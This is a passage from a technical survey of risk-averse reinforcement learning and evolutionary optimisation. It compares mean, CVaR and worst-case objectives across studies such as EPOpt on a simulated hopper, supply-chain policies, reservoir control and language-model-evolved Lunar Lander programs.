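The task is difficult because the worst-case wind changes as the controller adapts. Miyagi, Miyauchi and colleagues (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolutionary Strategy with Worst-Case Ranking Approximation for Min–Max Optimization*, explain that when the wind blows towards the berth, a controller does better by keeping the ship at a distance. When the wind blows away from the berth, that controller leaves the ship too far out, so this wind becomes the worst case. A controller tuned for this second wind hits the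 berth under the first. The best compromise is not the best controller for either wind, and a search that keeps optimizing for the current worst wind may never converge to it.

Miyagi and colleagues instead run a separate search for the worst wind for each candidate. To save simulations, each search starts from winds that were bad for earlier candidates and stops early, since the algorithm needs only an approximate ranking. When wind direction was uncertain, this often produced controllers that avoided collisions in their worst case, while the older methods tended to fail. In a setting where an older method already avoided collisions, that method had the better worst-case score. The extra searches seem worthwhile mainly when the worst scenario changes a lot from one candidate to the next.

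Testing on a fixed list of winds would take less computation, but a controller that handles every wind on the list may fail in winds that fall between them. Miyagi and colleagues cite the earlier docking study as evidence of this.

### CVaR fitness for a supply chain

*MORSE* (Kotecha and del Rio Chanona, 2025) directly compares mean and CVaR fitness. It evolves neural networks that decide how much stock to order and how to transport it when demand and delivery times are random. The search aims for high profit, low emissions and short delivery times. It keeps a range of policies that trade these off, favouring those that no other policy beats on every goal.

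The ordinary version scores each goal by its average over the test episodes, while the risk-averse version uses its CVaR over 500 episodes. Both scores come from the same kind of rollouts, so CVaR needs no new simulations if the search already runs 500 episodes. At α = 0.1, the tail would contain 50 episodes, enough for a fairly steady estimate.

Kotecha and del Rio Chanona then picked one policy at random from the cautious set, compared it with one from the ordinary set, and ran each 1,000 times. The cautious policy had the better CVaR on all three goals. This is encouraging, because a policy that only made a different trade-off would usually do worse on at least one goal. The 1,000 runs measure these two policies accurately, but a single pair can't show how reliably policies from the cautious set have better CVaR than those from the ordinary set.

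Computing CVaR separately for each goal also means that the three scores may cover different sets of bad episodes, since the episodes with the lowest profit may not be those with the highest emissions. An operator worried about doing badly on all three goals in the same episode would need to combine the goals within each episode before computing CVaR.

### Programs written by a language model

Evolution can also search over programs, which have no gradient. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to write and revise short Python programs that land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander. Each program's fitness was its mean return over ten episodes. A landing counted as a success if the return was at least 200.

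| Policy | Mean return | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program, 59 lines | 143.6 | 70% |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 214 | 60% |

Guo and colleagues describe the program as more reliable on safety-critical measures because it lands successfully more often, but the mean returns suggest that its bad episodes are worse than the network's. The best 60% of the program's episodes all return at least 200, so the worst 40% can average no more than (143.6 − 0.6 × 200)/0.4 = 59. If the network's successful landings average no more than 300, its worst 40% average at least (214 − 0.6 × 300)/0.4 = 85, which makes it better by CVaR at α = 0.4. Its failures are probably mostly near misses, while the program's include many crashes. The gap in success rates may also be small, since in a test of ten episodes it would be a single landing.

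Program evolution seems well suited to tail fitness because calls to the language model use most of the compute, so running 500 episodes per program instead of ten would add relatively little. With only ten episodes, CVaR at 0.1 would be the score of the single worst episode.

The language model can also use information that a fitness score leaves out. The best of the three search methods included episode statistics and descriptions of failures in its prompts. It reached an average return of 67, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two, with each method using about 45 model calls. A designer could include the worst episodes in the prompt while still selecting programs by their mean score.

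None of these experiments compares mean, CVaR and worst-case fitness on the same task. A fair comparison would give each the same total number of episodes, repeat the search several times, and score the final policies on new scenarios by all three measures. If the totals differed, worst-case fitness could look better simply because its search ran more episodes.

### Robustness to changed parameters

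Evolution strategies have a built-in form of robustness that is easy to confuse with robustness to scenarios. The version in SMC-ES, like the one that Carvalho and Nolfi use, maximises the average return of many slightly altered copies of the policy:

average over random z of J(θ + σz).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, z is random noise, and σ sets the size of the noise. The method therefore favours policies for which nearby parameters also do well.

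Suppose a policy has one parameter, and its return is 100 within 0.01 of one value, 80 within 0.1 of another, and 0 everywhere else. With σ = 0.02, altered copies of the policy at the first value average about 38, because most of them miss the narrow peak, while copies at the second average almost exactly 80. The search therefore favors the second value, even though the first has the higher return.

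Joel Lehman and colleagues found in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) that walking policies trained with an evolution strategy lost less return when their parameters were randomly changed than equally good policies trained with a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method.

This is useful when an engineer rounds a network's parameters to fit it on a small chip, but it does not ensure that a robot can handle a new floor. If every training floor has good grip, a policy and all its neighbours can score 100 in training and fall on the first slippery floor. The formula also averages over the parameter changes, so a high score does not guarantee good performance under the worst of them.

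A designer can target both kinds of robustness by making J a tail score over scenarios, as SMC-ES does when it scores each altered copy by its worst result. The two kinds still need separate tests, one that changes only the parameters and one that changes only the scenarios.

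## What training for the tail gains and what it costs

The price of choosing policy B over policy A is 10 points of mean return. This is a net figure, since B scores 20 points less in nine scenarios and 80 more in the tenth. If a cautious policy gains G points in the bad scenarios and loses L points in the others, it has the higher mean whenever bad scenarios make up more than

L / (L + G)

of real use. For A and B this break-even frequency is 20/(20 + 80), the 20% found earlier.

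A tail score is harder to optimise than the mean, so part of the average return lost in training for the tail may be due to the algorithm learning badly.

### EPOpt

Much of the later work on tail training for simulated robots builds on EPOpt, the algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues tested on the hopper. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 240 hoppers with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
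2. Run one episode on each.
3. Keep the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns (ε has the role of α). At ε = 0.1, this leaves 24 episodes.
4. Update the policy on those episodes with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start, so the main comparison used ε = 1 (ordinary domain randomisation) for the first 100 of its 200 iterations.

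One experiment varied only the torso mass. Three policies, each trained on a single mass (3, 6 or 9), fell over at masses only slightly different from the one they were trained on. A policy trained with EPOpt at ε = 0.1, on masses drawn around 6, hopped well at almost every mass from 3 to 9, with almost no loss in performance at any of them. This shows the value of varying the mass during training, but it provides little evidence about training for the tail, because the other three policies each trained on only one mass.

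In a second experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues separated the two effects by training policies with different values of ε and testing them on a grid of physical settings.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average hopper | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
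| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the hoppers during training nearly doubled the mean return. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the mean by 161 points, or 5%, but more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper stays up, so this is a large practical improvement. Reducing ε further to 0.05 lowered the mean by another 174 points and also lowered the 10th percentile, while the 5th percentile rose by only 44 points. Each update at ε = 0.05 used just 12 episodes, so some of this loss may come from poor learning.

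These percentiles don't show how bad the worst results are. Even at ε = 0.1, the 5th percentile is 1,618, which suggests that the hopper still fell in at least one in twenty settings. The performance lost by training for the tail may also look smaller in these tests than it was in training. If the test grid was evenly spaced, it contained a larger share of extreme hoppers than the bell-curve training distribution, and the cautious policy has an advantage on those.

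Rajeswaran and colleagues do not report how many training runs produced these figures, so each row may describe a single trained policy. The results look somewhat noisy, with a 10th percentile of 1,516 at ε = 0.75 but only 1,196 at ε = 0.5. The general pattern is believable, but the sharp improvement from ε = 0.2 to ε = 0.1 could partly be luck.

Another experiment varied the hopper's torso mass, which had been fixed at 6 during training while friction, damping and inertia varied. The ε = 0.1 policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training included different masses. It was compared only with a policy trained on one fixed hopper, so domain randomisation alone might have done as well.

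### Later tests of EPOpt

Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, repeated the mass experiment with five full training runs. (Ravindran also co-wrote the EPOpt paper.) Their method fits a curve that predicts return from torso mass, then runs episodes mainly on the hoppers with low predicted returns. It uses 24 episodes to fit the curve and 24 for the update, 80% fewer than EPOpt's 240. In all but one setting, the policies did about as well as the best published EPOpt results, or better. This supports the finding that one policy can handle the whole range of masses, but the experiment did not repeat the comparison between values of ε.

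*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) provides the most independent test of EPOpt. It combines EPOpt with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on six tasks, with five runs each. The table shows average success rates.

| Algorithm | Standard task | Varied as in training | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
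| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |

With PPO, training on the worst tenth using EPOpt raised average success rather than lowering it. On the hopper, PPO alone succeeded in 40% of varied conditions, and PPO with EPOpt succeeded in nearly twice as many. With A2C, EPOpt generally failed to learn even the standard task. Results with recurrent networks, which have a memory, were also poor.

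EPOpt with PPO helped on the three tasks where the agent chooses a continuous force and hurt on the three with a few discrete actions. Packer and colleagues conclude that continuous actions are important. Flat tails may also explain two of the failures. In those tasks the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so every episode that runs out of time has the same return. If more than a tenth of episodes fail, the worst tenth all have identical returns, which can stall training, as it did in the guarded maze.

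*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) tested a CVaR method at α = 0.25 on a four-legged robot. Over ten runs, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar mean return by the end.

### When several policies share the best tail score

Some of the loss in mean return is avoidable, because policies with the same CVaR can have very different means. Suppose an episode is going well, and the quantile that marks the edge of the tail is a return of 10. The agent can take a guaranteed total of 12, or a gamble that ends at 10 or 30 with equal probability. Neither choice can put the episode below the quantile, so CVaR is the same either way, but the gamble averages 20.

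Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, found that the planning method of Chow and colleagues would take the 12. Once an episode is safely out of the tail, that planner gives it no weight and simply protects its worst possible result. Rigter and colleagues call this behaviour CVaR-WC, for worst case. Their alternative, CVaR-EV (expected value), works like this:

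1. Find a policy with the best CVaR and estimate the quantile of its returns.
2. Follow that policy until the episode can no longer affect the tail.
3. From then on, allow only actions that still guarantee a total at or above the quantile, and choose among them for the highest mean.

They ran each policy 20,000 times. In the inventory task, a shop buys stock before it knows the demand. In the betting game, a player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. Converted from costs, the results were:

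| Policy | Profit, CVaR at 0.02 | Mean profit | Money, CVaR at 0.2 | Mean money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-WC | 13.5 | 113.8 | 8.0 | 17.1 |
| CVaR-EV | 13.1 | 149.6 | 8.1 | 24.4 |
| Highest mean | −16.4 | 164.4 | 2.6 | 41.7 |

In the inventory task, CVaR-EV recovered about 70% of the mean profit that CVaR-WC had lost, with nearly the same CVaR. It recovered 30% in the betting game and only 7% in a route-planning task with real Los Angeles traffic data. In the route-planning task, the fastest route averaged 120 minutes, compared with 164 for CVaR-EV and 167 for CVaR-WC, so nearly all of the extra time was needed to improve CVaR.

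The first step uses the planning shortcut that Hau and colleagues later showed can select the wrong policy, so the CVaRs in the table may not be the best possible. The third step does not depend on the shortcut, because switching to actions that guarantee at least the quantile cannot lower CVaR, whatever the starting policy.

Worst-case scoring can leave similar ties. Grand-Clément proves that any policy with the best worst case is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it in every scenario. Under mild conditions, at least one such policy is fully Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties among policies with the best worst case by choosing one with the highest expected return when the transition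 probabilities are not fully adversarial.

### Maintenance slots and dry seasons

Caution can improve results only if it changes a decision. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) tests when it does, using four simulated machines over six time periods. The planner has an uncertain estimate of how long each machine will last and can service one, two or three machines per period. The paper compares the schedule that minimises expected cost with the one that minimises expected cost plus half the average cost of the worst tenth of futures. Every possible schedule was checked, since there are at most 2,401, so poor optimisation cannot explain the results.

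The cautious schedule worked best when the estimates were fairly accurate and the workshop could service at least two machines per period. It cut the cost of the worst tenth by 13.4% and moved more than half of the machines to a different period. It raised the average cost by only 0.2 units, within the 1.5 units the researchers treat as acceptable. When the estimates were very uncertain, the planner couldn't tell which machines to service first, so the effect on tail cost ranged from a 0.5% reduction to a 0.4% increase. With room for three machines per period, both methods then chose identical schedules. When the workshop could service only one machine per period, there was little room to change the order.

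Each combination had ten repetitions with newly generated machines. The largest benefits were consistent, but the harm is too small to be evidence that caution itself does damage.

Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026), in *InFlow*, studied a simulated reservoir that stores water for power generation. When water runs short, the operator has to buy expensive thermal power. They trained policies with a nested entropic score at two levels of caution and then measured the average cost of the worst tenth of 9,000 simulated years. The changes relative to a policy trained on the mean were:

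| Dry-season inflow | Caution | Average cost | Cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumed | Mild | +0.2% | −4.2% |
| As the model assumed | Strong | +4.6% | −11.2% |
| 40% lower | Mild | −1.2% | −4.0% |
| 40% lower | Strong | −0.4% | −11.5% |

The cautious policies assign a higher value to stored water before the dry season. If the model is right, the operator usually pays for holding back water it doesn't need. If the model is too optimistic, the extra water is useful much more often, and strong caution no longer costs more (the 0.4% saving is indistinguishable from zero).

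The break-even formula shows how much error this takes. With strong caution, a year outside the worst tenth costs about 0.0078 units more, and a year inside it costs 0.0359 less. Strong caution therefore breaks even if bad years make up roughly 18% of the total instead of 10%. Mild caution breaks even at about 11%, so its net cost is close to zero. By the same rough calculation, the CVaR-EV inventory policy breaks even only if bad runs make up about a third of all runs instead of 2%, so a shop would need a strong reason to avoid losses before that policy made sense.

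The reservoir model is not calibrated to a real reservoir, and Affognon and colleagues did not report a test with years wetter than those in the model. The premium would probably be larger in such years.

### Refusing good bets

At α = 0.02, the best policy in the betting game of Rigter and colleagues is never to bet, even though each unit of money bet gains 0.95 on average. A bet has a 70% chance of winning its own value, a 5% chance of winning ten times its value and a 25% chance of losing. A player who never bets always finishes with 5 units, while one who maximises the mean finishes with about 42 on average but with nothing in the worst 2% of games.

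Over 100 games, the first player would collect 500 units and the second about 4,200, so refusing to bet makes sense only if a single loss would be disastrous. The designer can't determine from the CVaR calculation whether a loss would be that serious. A small α can therefore produce a policy that has the best possible score but is useless in practice.

A cautious policy may also protect some people by leaving others worse off. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A milder treatment protects those few but leaves most patients slightly worse off. Rigter suggests that letting each patient choose may be better still. This seems right, since patients with the same medical risks can disagree about which are worth taking.

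### Training on the wrong scenarios

A policy trained on a fixed set of scenarios can learn to handle the tail scenarios in that set without becoming more robust in general. This happened to a small degree in the maintenance study. On the 300 futures used to choose the schedules, the cautious schedule cannot have a worse tail than the schedule with the lowest expected cost. If it did, the lowest-cost schedule would do better on both parts of the cautious schedule's objective. The 0.4% deterioration appeared only on 2,000 new futures, so it came from fitting the original sample, which had only 30 futures in its tail.

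Drawing new scenarios at every iteration, as EPOpt does, prevents the policy from memorising particular ones. The policy can still overfit to the range they are drawn from, as the walking robots' results on held-out stairs showed. Varying one parameter in training also does not always protect against changes in another. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), domain randomisation gave little benefit over standard training when the test changed a parameter that training had not varied.

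Very broad variation can also make a policy overcautious on the normal robot, and implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong lessons, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Tail training makes this worse, because robots with implausible parameters make up a larger share of the tail than of the whole training set.

Poorly chosen ranges can also hurt mean training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* reports that domain randomisation was the most robust method on one task when the ranges were well chosen. When they were poorly chosen, it did worse than adversarial training even on the scenarios it had trained on, possibly because the policy exploited the easy part of the range. Tail training can counter this tendency. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion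 Policies* (2019) lets the algorithm adjust the range of hopper torso sizes as it trains. The range ended up wider with EPOpt than with ordinary PPO, which suggests that EPOpt was less biased towards easy hoppers.

Data from the real robot can correct a bad distribution. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this with a simulated hopper in place of a real robot. Its masses and frictions were far from the likely values in the initial distribution. After each episode on this hopper, they gave more probability to settings that explained its movements and retrained the policy. The policy kept the hopper up after five episodes and performed well after 11. Learning from scratch on the same hopper would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. A physical robot could be harder to identify, because this hopper was simulated and the initial distribution gave its settings some probability.

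### The case for plain domain randomisation

A sceptic could argue that most tail training is unnecessary. At ε = 0.1, EPOpt discards nine tenths of its episodes, and the trainer could instead use them to train on the average. If one policy can do well in every scenario, it will rank highly by mean, CVaR and minimum alike, and enough training on the average may find it.

Several results support this view:

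- Plain A2C had the highest success rate outside its training conditions in the study by Packer and colleagues, 64% compared with 59% for EPOpt with PPO.
- In *Learning When to Act* (2026), varying a pendulum's mass during training reduced the activation rate of a safety backup from about 30% to zero when the mass was 30% below normal. The cost to normal performance was negligible.
- *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) found that domain randomisation still beat its own adversarial method at making a real four-legged robot walk.
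- *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, for simple linear systems, domain randomisation improves with more data at the best possible long-run rate. The best known guarantee for robust control is weaker, and the researchers conjecture that its caution is to blame.

More training cannot remove a real conflict between scenarios, however. In the guarded maze, an agent trained on the mean becomes more likely to take the dangerous short route as training continues. Over the last 100 iterations of the hopper experiment, the ε = 1 policy learned from ten times as many episodes as the ε = 0.1 policy, but its 10th percentile was still less than half as high. In the *Optimal Transport Perturbations* experiments, domain randomisation earned 14% more reward than standard safe training but met the safety limits in only 76% of tests, fewer than either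 robust method.

None of these studies gives domain randomisation a larger total training budget and then compares performance in the worst scenarios, so the sceptic's main claim is untested. Widening the range of variation cannot reliably replace extra training. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), a narrow range often improved performance under changed physics, but wider ranges could reduce the gains.

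Tail training may also come to need fewer extra episodes, since newer methods avoid running episodes that they would discard. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), Wen, Tao and colleagues train a network to predict which scenarios will be hard and run only those. A policy update can make hard scenarios easy, so the network predicts difficulty one update ahead.

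*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that training for average performance is reasonable when developers can check that good average results carry over to real use, but unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in rare conditions that developers cannot test well enough.

### Mixing the mean and CVaR

A designer who wants some protection without ignoring ordinary outcomes can train on

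(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR,

where w is between 0 and 1. With CVaR at α = 0.1, policy A ranks first when w is below 0.1 and B when it is above 0.125. Between these values, C ranks first, although it never does by CVaR alone at any α. So a mixture can select a compromise that neither extreme would choose, but here only within a narrow range of w.

As long as w is below 1, every scenario keeps some weight in the mixture, so a policy that maximises the mixture is always Pareto optimal, and the algorithm can still learn from successful episodes. The objective in the maintenance study, the average plus half of CVaR at 0.1, gives each future in the worst tenth six times the weight of a future outside it.

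A score can also use weights that decline smoothly from the worst outcomes to the best. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, favour such scores because CVaR can be too pessimistic when the whole distribution matters. In their example, a cautious plan returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, while an aggressive plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The aggressive plan has the better mean, 26 against 18.7, but its CVaR at 0.1 is −100, while the cautious plan's is 7. One of their smoother scores equals the expected lower result of two independent runs. The cautious plan still ranks higher on this score, but by a much smaller margin than under CVaR, with 17.4 against 13.4.

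Rigter and colleagues point out that a weighted mixture may lower CVaR to improve the mean, which CVaR-EV never does. A designer with a firm safety requirement can instead set a minimum CVaR and maximise the mean among the policies that meet it. If the requirement is a CVaR of at least 40 at α = 0.1, B and C qualify, and C has the higher mean, at 85. It can be difficult to choose a requirement that some policy can meet, since a minimum of 90 would rule out all three.
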